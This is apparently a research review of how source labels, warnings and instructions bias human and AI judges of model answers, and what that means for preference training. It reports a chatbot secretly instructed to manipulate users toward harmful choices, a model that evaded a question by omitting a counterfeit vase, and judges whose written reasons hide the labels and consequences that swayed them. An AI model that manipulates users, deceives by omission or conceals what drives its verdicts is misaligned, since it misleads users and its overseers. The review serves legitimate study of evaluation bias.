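Haverals and Martin found that AI judges were more sensitive to labels than people were. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found the reverse. They showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories, half of them containing a logical fallacy, such as the argument that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each person saw either the same source label on every comment or no labels. People rated how logical each comment was from 1 to 5.

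People who saw no label gave comments containing a fallacy an average score of 2.40. Those told that an AI had written the comments gave 2.53, and those told that a human had written them gave 3.35. The average was 3.37 with the label "human with AI assistance" and 2.59 with "AI with human assistance". Sound comments scored about the same in every group. The human label therefore made people more lenient toward bad arguments, by almost a full point, while the AI label didn't make them harsher. People in the groups with a human or AI-assisted human author also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits with less careful reading.

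Three AI judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same comments, and no two labels produced significantly different scores. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also among the eight models that Sun and colleagues tested on health answers, where labels did shift the ratings, so the choice of model can't fully explain the different results. Judges can spot a fallacy from the comment alone, but assessing the reliability of a health answer requires outside facts, and they may use the label in place of those facts.

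Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They had six older models choose between two explanations of a factual matter, or between two stories, each with a sentence saying who had written it. Swapping the labels "human" and "language model" changed how often GPT-4o picked the first text by 6 percentage points for explanations and 16 for stories. The change was also larger for stories with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (7 points for explanations, 25 for stories), Meta's Llama 3 (6 and 11) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (6 and 7). With 100 pairs of each kind, the smaller differences could be chance, but none of these four judges was less sensitive to the labels on stories.

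In the largest experiment, an AI label had almost no effect. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 judgments from four models, which rated their agreement with short statements on topics such as lockdowns and healthcare. Compared with giving no label, telling a judge that a language model had written the statement lowered agreement by 0.3 to 0.9 points out of 100 in three models and raised it by 0.6 in OpenAI's o3-mini. The models already rated their agreement with most statements at 90 or more, so scores had little room to rise but plenty of room to fall.

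A field experiment in a more ordinary setting found a pattern similar to the health study's. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content -- Until They Know It's AI*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) showed people answers to popular questions and told half of the participants whether a person or an AI had written each answer. People preferred the AI answers overall, but the preference was much weaker among those who knew the source.

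### What judges write about the label

Marioriyad and colleagues asked each AI judge to give a short reason for its choice. The reasons mentioned the label saying who wrote the text 0 to 2% of the time, even for a model such as Google's Gemma 3, whose choices between stories moved by 45 points when the labels were swapped. A developer could therefore miss the bias when reading the reasons.

The judges could have mentioned the labels, since some of them did when the label was about something else. When a label described an author as educated or uneducated, Qwen3 mentioned it in 76% of its reasons for choosing between factual explanations, and Gemma 3 did so in 58%. For stories, the rates fell to 13% and 6.5%, even though Qwen3's choices between stories shifted by 74 points.

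A judge can also mention a label that barely affects its choices. Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual questions, but its choices hardly shifted. How often a judge mentions a label seems to be separate from how much the label affects it, so reading the reasons can miss a bias or suggest one that isn't there.

Judges' reasons can also mislead more subtly, by presenting the effect of the label as a finding about the text. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same judge discussed the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. In about a third of the pairs, the judge changed its choice, and its arguments usually changed too. Judges praised a translator's heavily misspelled Cockney version of the bus story for its deep commitment to the accent when it was correctly labeled. When it was labeled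 as AI-written, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible".

After the labels were swapped, judges' arguments about how well a text followed the rules of its style switched to the other text in 30% of pairs, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. For every type of argument, at least 85% of the switches favored the text labeled as human-written.

This resembles how students who watched Hannah take a test remembered different performances depending on her neighborhood. The resemblance is limited because the judges wrote their explanations after choosing, and Haverals and Martin warn that such explanations may not describe how the choice came about. The label could have determined the choice, and the judges could then have justified it. Either way, a method that uses a judge's written criticism to revise an answer would receive a complaint about misspelling, with no sign that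 the complaint depended on who supposedly wrote the text.

### What a label might tell the judge

None of the scores above separates an expectation of lying from other reasons to rate a source lower. For example, when the coding assistant claims to have timed a slow web page at 1.9 seconds, a rater who learns that an AI wrote the answer might think the timing is invented. The rater might also think that AI models are bad at diagnosing slow pages, that the answer shows less effort, or that a well-known engineer would have put it better. In the formula s(y) = q(y) − λ · P(deceptive | y), the first belief raises P(deceptive | y) and the others lower the quality term q, but the score falls either way.

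The tasks make some of these explanations more likely than others. A Cockney story about a bus contains no claims that the reader is meant to believe, so a judge who rejects it because of an AI label is hardly protecting itself from deception. The same goes for the story elements that Chae and colleagues used and for Popov's question about writing quality. Deception matters more in the health study, because a false health answer can do harm. But its trust score averages ratings of 13 statements, including whether the information is impartial, useful and easy to read. None of them covers whether the author was trying to mislead anyone.

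Reputation explains some label effects better than honesty does. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts. All three models then chose the best post on each topic under no labels, true labels and false labels. The label "Claude" raised a post's chance of being chosen, whichever model wrote it, and the label "Gemini" lowered it. Gemini picked its own posts 45% of the time without labels and 11% of the time with true labels. When ChatGPT's posts were labeled "Claude", Gemini picked them 61% of the time.

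The sample was only thirty posts, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The direction is still informative, because a model that marks down its own name is probably repeating what its training text contained about which models write well, rather than expressing a suspicion that it lies. This may also explain why a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, favored sets labeled "your own selection" in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, where no brand name was involved.

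Unfamiliarity can count against a source too. In Marioriyad and colleagues' results, judges preferred experts to other humans, humans to language models, and language models to an "unknown source". Suspicion of AI can't explain why the unknown source came last, since a language model has a known origin. A small code-review test with 63 pieces of Python code produced a similar result. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b chose between merging the code immediately and spending a few minutes testing it first. Naming any author made it more likely to test. The label "an external assistant", which names no one and has no reputation, had the largest effect, lowering the probability of merging by 0.20. Testing a stranger's code first is sensible whether the stranger is dishonest or careless.

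A label also seems to have led some AI judges to score whether a statement was typical of its author instead of whether it was right. Germani and Spitale found the largest effects when the label gave the author's nationality. DeepSeek's reasoning model, developed in China, gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 out of 100 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. xAI's Grok 2 gave an argument for universal public healthcare 95 when it came from "a person" and 0 when it came from "a person from the USA", because the argument didn't match the American system.

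That kind of mismatch could lead a judge to suspect deception, since a statement that doesn't fit its speaker may seem insincere. But in the explanations that Germani and Spitale reprint, the judges criticize the view as out of place and don't accuse the writer of lying.

Nahar and colleagues came closest to asking raters about the author. After rating the comments, people answered questions about how much they trusted the commenter, and those who thought the commenter was human reported more trust. The questions covered feelings, beliefs about the commenter and willingness to rely on the comments. Someone could report low trust because they expected to be misled or because they expected mistakes. Telling these apart requires an experiment that gives the judge a specific reason to expect deception, such as an author's motive to mislead.

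## Do people and AI judges score differently when they expect dishonesty?

Warning a judge that a source may be lying tests the effect of suspicion more directly than an authorship label does. People who get such a warning tend to trust the source less, though many don't believe the warning. When their instructions mention deception, some AI judges change their verdicts a lot and others hardly at all. They often become more suspicious without getting better at spotting lies. Most experiments on AI judges used statements by people, such as hotel reviews and denials of cheating, so they are only indirect evidence about how a suspicious judge would score a model's answers.

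### Telling people that a chatbot is manipulative

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told each person one of three things: that the chatbot had no motives, that it cared about the user's well-being, or that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. About half of the people talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Within each half, everyone used the same chatbot.

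The people who had talked to GPT-3 then rated it on scales from 1 to 7. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report these averages:

| Statement rated | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" | Told "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| It was effective in giving mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| It was generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 |

People who heard the warning rated the chatbot 0.78 points less trustworthy than people who heard it had no motives, but they rated its advice almost the same. The differences in helpfulness could be due to chance. In the formula s(y) = q(y) − λ · P(deceptive | y), the warning seems to have raised the probability of deception and left the quality term alone. A rater who gives one overall score has to combine the two, and this experiment doesn't show how people would do that. With ELIZA, all of these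 ratings were close to the bottom of the scale in every group, and they didn't differ significantly depending on what people heard beforehand.

Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, MIT's news article about the experiment, that only 44% of people warned that the chatbot was malicious believed it, compared with 88% of those told it was caring. People who concluded that GPT-3 was manipulative rated its trustworthiness at 2.38 and its advice at 2.13, well below the ratings from people who saw no motive. But they reached that conclusion after talking to the chatbot, so a bad conversation could have caused both the suspicion and the low ratings.

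When people thought that GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and the chatbot's also became more negative as the conversation went on. This could matter when raters hold their own conversations with a model before scoring it, because a hostile rater may draw out worse answers. This effect can't occur when everyone scores the same finished text.

A more recent experiment warned people about a chatbot that was in fact manipulating them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful choice, such as a high-risk investment. After the third reply, 238 of them saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and people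 could click it to see the manipulative wording and the hidden incentive behind it. The other 250 chatted without the notice or tags.

People with the warnings scored the chatbot 3.51 out of 7 on having good intentions, and people without them scored it 5.02. Ratings of how ethical and reliable it was fell by about 0.8 standard deviations and ratings of how capable it was fell by about 0.5, so people lost more trust in its character than in its ability. People with the warnings also rated its advice as more biased and less helpful. Their opinions moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale toward the view the chatbot promoted, compared with 15.3 points for people without the warnings.

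In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, the warning hardly affected ratings of the advice. One likely reason for the difference is that the newer warnings pointed to particular sentences and explained what was wrong with them. The lower scores in the newer experiment therefore reflect both a changed expectation and better information, and they were deserved because the chatbot was manipulative. Neither experiment shows how a convincing but false warning affects the score of an honest answer.

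After learning what the chatbot had been doing, people in both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less than they had before the study. A rater who has caught one model in a lie might be more suspicious of the next one, although the experiment measured this drop in trust only once, immediately afterward.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues placed the tags using the chatbot's own plans, in which it named the tactic it was about to use. They had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, but when two of them labeled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model doing the same job had a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11 with them. A rater sees only the replies, so even one with an accurate warning would struggle to tell which of them were manipulative.

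### Most people believe what they read

People who haven't been warned about lies usually lean toward belief. This truth bias is a tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants, and researchers usually measure it as the share of statements people judge true. When half the statements are lies, a share above 50% shows the bias. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that people judged 59 to 64% of statements true and were right 50 to 53% of the time, which is close to chance. If half the statements were lies, someone in the middle of both ranges would believe about 63% of the true statements and 60% of the lies.

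Timothy Levine's truth-default theory explains this as a sensible habit. Most of what people tell each other is honest, so they assume honesty without thinking about it until something makes them suspicious, such as learning that the speaker has a motive to lie. The habit works well in daily life, where lies are fairly rare, but badly in experiments where half the statements are lies. If raters bring it to their work, they will usually err toward trusting the model. The ratings of the manipulative chatbot fit this, since people who got no warning gave its intentions 5 out of 7.

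In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues (2020) tested how information about a possible motive to lie affects people's ratings of a statement. They gave 300 people, nearly all students, one of three versions of a written statement in which a woman accused a coworker of trying to sexually assault her. The longest version contained many features that forensic psychologists associate with real memories, such as unusual details and admissions of having forgotten something, and the other two contained progressively fewer. Some people first read that the coworker had won a promotion over her and that the two had recently argued. Others read that the two got on well and that she had recently won a promotion, and a third group read nothing about a motive.

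At least 82% of people judged the statement true, whichever version they saw, if they had read nothing about a motive or had read that there wasn't one. Among people who had read about a motive, the share fell to about 50% for the two weaker versions but didn't fall for the strongest. People paid attention to the statement's quality only when they were suspicious. The hypothetical rater who takes off points for suspected lying likewise counts suspicious features only when the prior probability of lying is above zero.

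The same people also scored the statement's vividness, amount of detail and similar qualities. Schemmel and colleagues concluded that the motive didn't affect these scores. If so, people saw the same text and drew a different conclusion from it. The students who watched Hannah's test reasoned less well, since they remembered two different performances from one tape. But the averages leave some room for doubt. The middle version scored 17.2 out of 25 among people who had read about a motive and 19.3 among those who had read nothing, while the strongest version scored a point higher with a motive than without.

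The three versions were 992, 528 and 297 words long, so suspicious readers in effect believed the long statement and doubted the shorter ones. If raters treat chatbots' answers the same way, suspicion could add to the preference for long answers already seen in human preference data.

Schemmel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which expecting a suspect to be guilty changed how people read polygraph charts only when the charts were unclear. Both results suggest that suspicion affects ambiguous evidence most, although in their own experiment the weakest statement lost as much credibility as the middle one.

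General distrust seems to matter less than a specific reason for doubt. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) found no evidence that people who trust others less judge fewer statements to be true. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues tested explainer videos with 897 Canadian adults. The videos, which showed how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to create political disinformation or art, made people more likely to call online news false but no better at telling true news from false. A rater who has read a lot about lying chatbots may react similarly, although the people in this study judged news, not a chatbot's answers.

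### How instructions change an AI judge's verdicts

Early chatbots judged statements true even more often than people did. In experiments by Markowitz and Hancock, language models called 67 to 99% of statements true. GPT-3.5 called 99% true when the question was neutral, and still called 97% true when the question was worded to arouse suspicion. When told that half the statements were deceptive, it called 67% true.

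Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, repeated the test with eight newer models. Each judged 200 hotel reviews, half honest and half deceptive, under three wordings. In the first, the models were asked neutrally whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. In the second, they were told that the text "might be deceptive or truthful", and in the third, that half of the descriptions were deceptive. The table shows how often two of the models called a review deceptive.

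| Wording | Claude 3.5 Haiku, honest reviews | Claude 3.5 Haiku, deceptive reviews | OpenAI o3, honest reviews | OpenAI o3, deceptive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8% | 33% | 25% | 59% |
| Might be deceptive | 26% | 43% | 26% | 75% |
| Half are deceptive | 39% | 50% | 26% | 60% |

As the wording became more suspicious, the share of lies Claude 3.5 Haiku caught rose by 17 percentage points, but the share of honest reviews it called deceptive rose by 31. If each "deceptive" verdict took 4 points off a review's score, deceptive reviews would lose an average of 1 point more than honest ones under the neutral wording, 0.68 more under the second and 0.44 more under the third. A model trained on those verdicts would get less reward for honesty when the judge's wording was more suspicious.

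With o3, the same penalty would lower the scores of deceptive reviews by 1.36 points more than those of honest ones under the neutral wording, and by 1.96 points more under the second. Mentioning deception therefore improved o3's judgment, but the improvement disappeared under the third wording. GPT-4.1 barely changed, calling 94.5% of reviews truthful under the neutral wording and 93% under the second. With only 100 reviews of each kind, differences of a few points could be chance, and all of these models are now out of date. Still, the same warning can improve one judge, worsen another and leave a third about the same.

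Telling a judge how liars behave has a larger effect than telling it that lying is possible. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models the core principles of seven theories of deception, one theory at a time, and asked them to judge 700 statements by people. The statements included court testimony, opinions about friends and denials of cheating in a trivia game. In half of the 39,200 judgments, the models could also read passages from academic works on the theory.

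Accuracy varied little between theories, from 50.9% to 58.8%, but the share of statements that the models judged truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. The lowest share came from the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people give checkable details and liars avoid them. The highest came from truth-default theory. Levine, who coauthored the study with Markowitz, developed that theory, so he took no part in building the systems or analyzing the results.

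Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a default rule for inconclusive evidence but did little to help them identify lies. The passages from academic works also made little difference, lowering the share judged truthful from 59.7% to 57.0%. In training, a judge's written principles could have an effect similar to the theory's. Two developers might give the same judge equally reputable descriptions of how liars write, and one version would rate most answers truthful while the other rated most of them dishonest.

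A theory could also change which of two answers suspicion hurts. The coding assistant's claim that it timed a slow page at 1.9 seconds is a detail the user could check, so a judge that follows the verifiability approach might take it as a sign of honesty, which means a likelihood ratio below 1 in the formula. The suspicious rater in the earlier example took it as a sign of lying, with a ratio of 3.

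The situation can make a judge suspicious even when its instructions don't. In Markowitz and Levine (2025), *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged 71.7% of people truthful when they talked about their friends, but judged more than three-quarters of people interviewed about cheating to be lying. In one of the experiments, the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, according to Michigan State University's MSUToday (2025). Telling the model to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

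Asking an AI judge to reason step by step can also make it more suspicious. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to write arguments for a given claim and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the claim, whether or not the claim was true. Language models, including larger ones, called most of the arguments honest. When told to reason step by step, they called too many deceptive instead. The models did little better than chance at classifying these arguments.

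The models' explanations suggest one reason, which is that they tended to treat an argument as honest if it was factually correct or included personal opinions. But someone can argue for a true claim without believing it. Developers often ask AI judges to reason before giving a verdict, and this could change how suspicious the judges are even if the developers never mention honesty.

### What counts as deceptive

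A judge also needs a definition of deception, and small differences in that definition can change how many answers it labels deceptive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of instructions for the same AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each test gives a model some sensitive facts and a question that touches on them. In one, an assistant at a museum has been told that a prized Ming vase is probably counterfeit, and the curator asks whether the collection is ready for a gala. The judge also sees these facts, so it has more information than a rater who sees only an answer.

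Under the older instructions, the judge had to choose between truthful and deceptive. The newer ones added an "ambiguous" category and told the judge to call an answer deceptive if it tried to make the reader believe even one thing the facts didn't support. The judge read 200 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and called 23.5% of them deceptive under the older instructions and 30.0% under the newer ones.

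The two sets of labels differed on 27 answers. A person reviewed these without seeing either label and called 9 deceptive, 11 truthful and 7 ambiguous. Labels from the newer instructions matched the person's 15 times, and labels from the older ones matched 10 times. But 18 of the 27 answers were labeled deceptive only under the newer instructions, and the person called only 9 of the 27 deceptive, so at least half of those 18 labels were unconfirmed.

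The stricter instructions did much better on a version of the model that had learned to deceive more often in training. Under them, 74.0% of its answers were labeled deceptive, against 57.5% under the older instructions. The reviewer agreed with the stricter labels that 28 of the 33 disputed answers were deceptive. For example, when the curator asked about the gala, this model talked about a new desk and didn't mention the vase. That answer was labeled truthful under the older instructions.

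The stricter instructions also produced some clear false positives. In another test, a vehicle's AI system was asked about a delivery route with a 35% risk of militant checkpoints, and it said the risk was "extremely high" without giving the figure. The stricter instructions led the judge to call this deceptive, but the reviewer thought the answer had disclosed the danger.

With the same instructions, the judge's extra accusations were mostly correct for a model that often deceived, but many were doubtful for a model that deceived less, as Bayes' rule would predict. The comparison relies on one reviewer, who saw only the disputed answers, so it can't show how often the judge was wrong about the same answer under both sets of instructions. It also tested two definitions of deception, neither of which told the judge how likely the model was to lie.

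AI judges can disagree even when they use the same definition of deception. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how language models' confidence relates to deception, had three other models relabel 600 answers using the main judge's exact instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the main judge on 81.7% of the answers, GPT-5.6 Luna on 80.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 69.5%. Kappa was 0.80 between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but only 0.39 between Gemini and the main judge. Changing the judge might therefore change which answers lose points for dishonesty, even if the instructions stay the same.

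### Telling a judge what its verdict will do

A sentence in a judge's instructions that has nothing to do with honesty can also affect how the judge treats ambiguous answers. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three AI judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) whether 1,520 answers were safe. Each judge assessed every answer under four versions of its instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One version didn't mention consequences. The others said that low-scoring models would need retraining, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

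Some of the answers were clearly safe, some refused to help, and some were openly harmful. Gupta and colleagues designed a fourth group to be ambiguous. One of these answers accurately described what happens when household cleaners mix but left out the safety advice a responsible answer would include. The ambiguity here is about harm, not whether the writer was lying.

The judges mostly became more lenient when they were told about the consequences of their scores, especially on ambiguous answers. On a set of harmful requests, DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of the ambiguous answers unsafe, but 23.3% when the prompt included a sentence saying that high scores would lead to the model's wider release. Gupta and colleagues had expected that sentence to make judges stricter, since an unsafe model would reach more people. They suggest that training may have taught the judges to avoid conflict whenever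 the stakes seem high, but they didn't test this.

The average effect was smaller, between 2.2 and 3.5 points for each judge and consequence on the two safety benchmarks. There, judges became more lenient in 46 of the 72 combinations of judge, type of answer and consequence, became stricter in 16 and didn't change in 10. On a third benchmark of ordinary questions, the share of flawed answers that DeepSeek-V3 called unsafe fell by 12.5 points when it read about wider release, but it became up to 11.3 points stricter toward refusals. Because the extra sentence changed the gap between its verdicts on flawed answers and refusals, the effect wouldn't cancel out in training.

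DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning across 4,560 judgments for words such as "retrain", "shut down" and "consequence", and found none. A keyword search can miss references that use different words, but Marioriyad and colleagues found a similar pattern with source labels, which changed judges' choices even though the judges almost never mentioned them in their reasons.

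These judges were told about the consequences of a verdict but nothing about the model's honesty. Telling judges that the model often lies might also affect ambiguous answers most, and judges might also leave that instruction out of their reasons. It would probably make verdicts stricter rather than more lenient, but the experiment didn't test this.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have compared an AI judge's scores for the same answers with and without a warning that the model under review is deceptive. The nearest test of AI judges is the one with hotel reviews, where the instructions raised the possibility of deception. But people wrote those reviews, and the judges classified them as truthful or deceptive rather than scoring their quality.

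The closest test with people is the 2023 chatbot experiment, in which participants heard that a particular AI would try to deceive them. Each participant then rated a conversation they had helped shape, and nobody chose between two answers to the same question, so the ratings can't show whether suspicion lowers one answer's score more than another's.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) had AI agents interact at three levels of trust. The agents detected deception less often as trust rose, and the result held when other AI judges graded the same interactions. This suggests that distrust helps an agent notice real deception, but an agent can also catch more lies by making more accusations, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the hotel reviews. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know how often the agent accuses honest speakers.

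## What do studies of preference data show about rater bias?

In the experiments so far, researchers chose what the rater would believe and then measured the scores. Developers have only the finished preference data, and they treat each choice between two answers as evidence of what the rater thought of them. This is valid only if the rater had a settled opinion and the choice expressed it. Several recent studies test this assumption, and others trace what happens to a bias in the data once a reward model has learned it. None of them measured whether raters thought the model was lying, so they can show how much such a belief could influence choices and what training would do with that influence, but not how common the belief is.

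### Does a choice reveal a preference?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF often doesn't reflect what raters actually prefer. They start with survey research by Converse, who found in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later, which suggests that they had no opinion to report. Later work in psychology found that people often form a preference while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when the same outcome is described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

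Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a request is, both on scales that go up to 100. The two scores differed by at least 15 points, the threshold for counting them as inconsistent, in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

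In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had given different scores to exactly the same answer from the same model. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side each time. An expectation that chatbots dodge questions might affect ratings in a similar way, although nobody measured that here. The 44 cases are all inconsistent ones, so these shares don't apply to ratings in general.

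Wording also affected harm scores. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. On three pairs of requests that meant the same thing, 16.7% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't just noise that averages away. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is still an open question whether filtering out the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

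Consistency checks can't detect a steady bias. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" scores consistently and looks reliable. A rater who always assumes that the chatbot is lying would look reliable too, and a filter for inconsistency would keep that rater's scores.

### People defend choices they didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. After half of the choices, they saw their chosen answer again and were asked why they chose it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. People failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

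One person picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised its "specific and accurate information".

Real platforms store the original choice and don't swap it, so the 91% figure doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Some people may also have noticed the swaps and not said so, since 40% showed some awareness of them. But the reasons people write after a choice can be about an answer they rejected, so a developer who asked raters afterward whether suspicion had affected their choices might not get a reliable reply.

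Fifteen AI judges took a similar test. After each chose an answer, Wu told it that it had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some models seem to have relied on their own earlier explanation, which was still in the conversation, to reject the statement. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5% of the time when it had explained its choice and 51.7% of the time when it had not.

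Social pressure had a larger effect. When Wu correctly told the judge which answer it had chosen but said the other was much better, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. A developer's remark about a model's honesty might also sway a judge, but Wu didn't test this.

### Where the rules leave room for expectations

Raters often work from broad principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, that don't settle every comparison. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the freedom raters have in applying these principles "alignment discretion", by analogy with a judge's discretion in court. In their scheme, principles reach a consensus on a pair of answers if at least one favors an answer and none favors the other. Raters need discretion when principles conflict, meaning they favor different answers, or are indifferent, meaning none favors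 either.

Expectations about honesty can affect ratings most in those cases, and they can also create a conflict between principles. Of the two answers about the slow web page, the one that reports a 1.9-second query is better under a principle of helpfulness. A rater who believes that the assistant timed the page can easily choose that answer, because a principle of honesty gives no reason against it. But if the rater thinks that the assistant made the number up, the other answer is better under a principle of honesty, and the rater has to decide which principle matters more.

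Buyl and colleagues studied two public safety datasets, the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They had GPT-4o compare each pair of answers on 21 principles, one at a time. The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of the pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, human raters went against it 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

Suspicion could explain some of those choices, but so could carelessness, a consideration missing from the list, or a mistake by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's own overall choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is unsurprising because it had also judged the principles. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%, so some of the human disagreement is probably with GPT-4o's reading of the principles.

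The reward models that Buyl and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF learned much of the raters' order of priorities. One reward model ordered 14% of the pairs of principles differently from the raters, and another 21%. The language models trained with those reward models differed from the raters on 44% and 71% of the pairs, about the same as before that training. Buyl and colleagues only asked each language model to choose between answers, so they may have missed changes in the answers it writes. Still, a reward model's leanings don't automatically carry over to the judgments of the language model trained with it.

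### Confident answers and a list of errors

An earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024), found that the wording of an answer affects how many mistakes raters find in it. The researchers gave models from 2023 hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

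| Style of answer | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, although those answers had the most. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores, at 0.68. The crowdworkers were judging accuracy, not deception, but the result fits the truth bias that people show when nothing makes them suspicious. A rater who expects lies might distrust the same confident wording, as the suspicious rater distrusted the exact timing.

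First impressions also seem to affect whether raters find errors. As an attention check, some crowdworkers saw an answer that belonged to a different question. They rightly called it irrelevant but also rated it less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people decide early that an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it, which resembles counting the prior twice.

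The paper's appendix reports a priming effect. One group of raters gave only an overall score, while another first checked each answer against a list of errors, such as factual mistakes and repetition. In almost every case, the second group's overall scores were more closely related to the errors. Each model's average score differed by at most 0.13 points on a five-point scale between the groups. The closer relation may be partly due to the same people marking the errors and giving the scores. If priming explains the rest, a checklist that includes dishonesty could make raters give more weight to whatever they take for dishonesty, even if they have no particular belief about the model.

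### How a small leaning grows

A few biased comparisons can have a large effect on a reward model if they all favor the same feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every pair containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two answers that were identical except that one used a list, the model scored the version with the list higher 51% of the time, close to neutral. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. When these made up 0.14% of the data, about 100 pairs at most, the figure rose to 71.5%. At 0.7% of the data, it was 77.5%.

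Zhang and colleagues also used reward models with such biases to train language models, which then wrote more lists and bold text, partly because adding a list is easier than writing a better answer. The effect was stronger when training repeatedly scored the model's newest answers, because the model could keep moving toward whatever the reward model overvalued.

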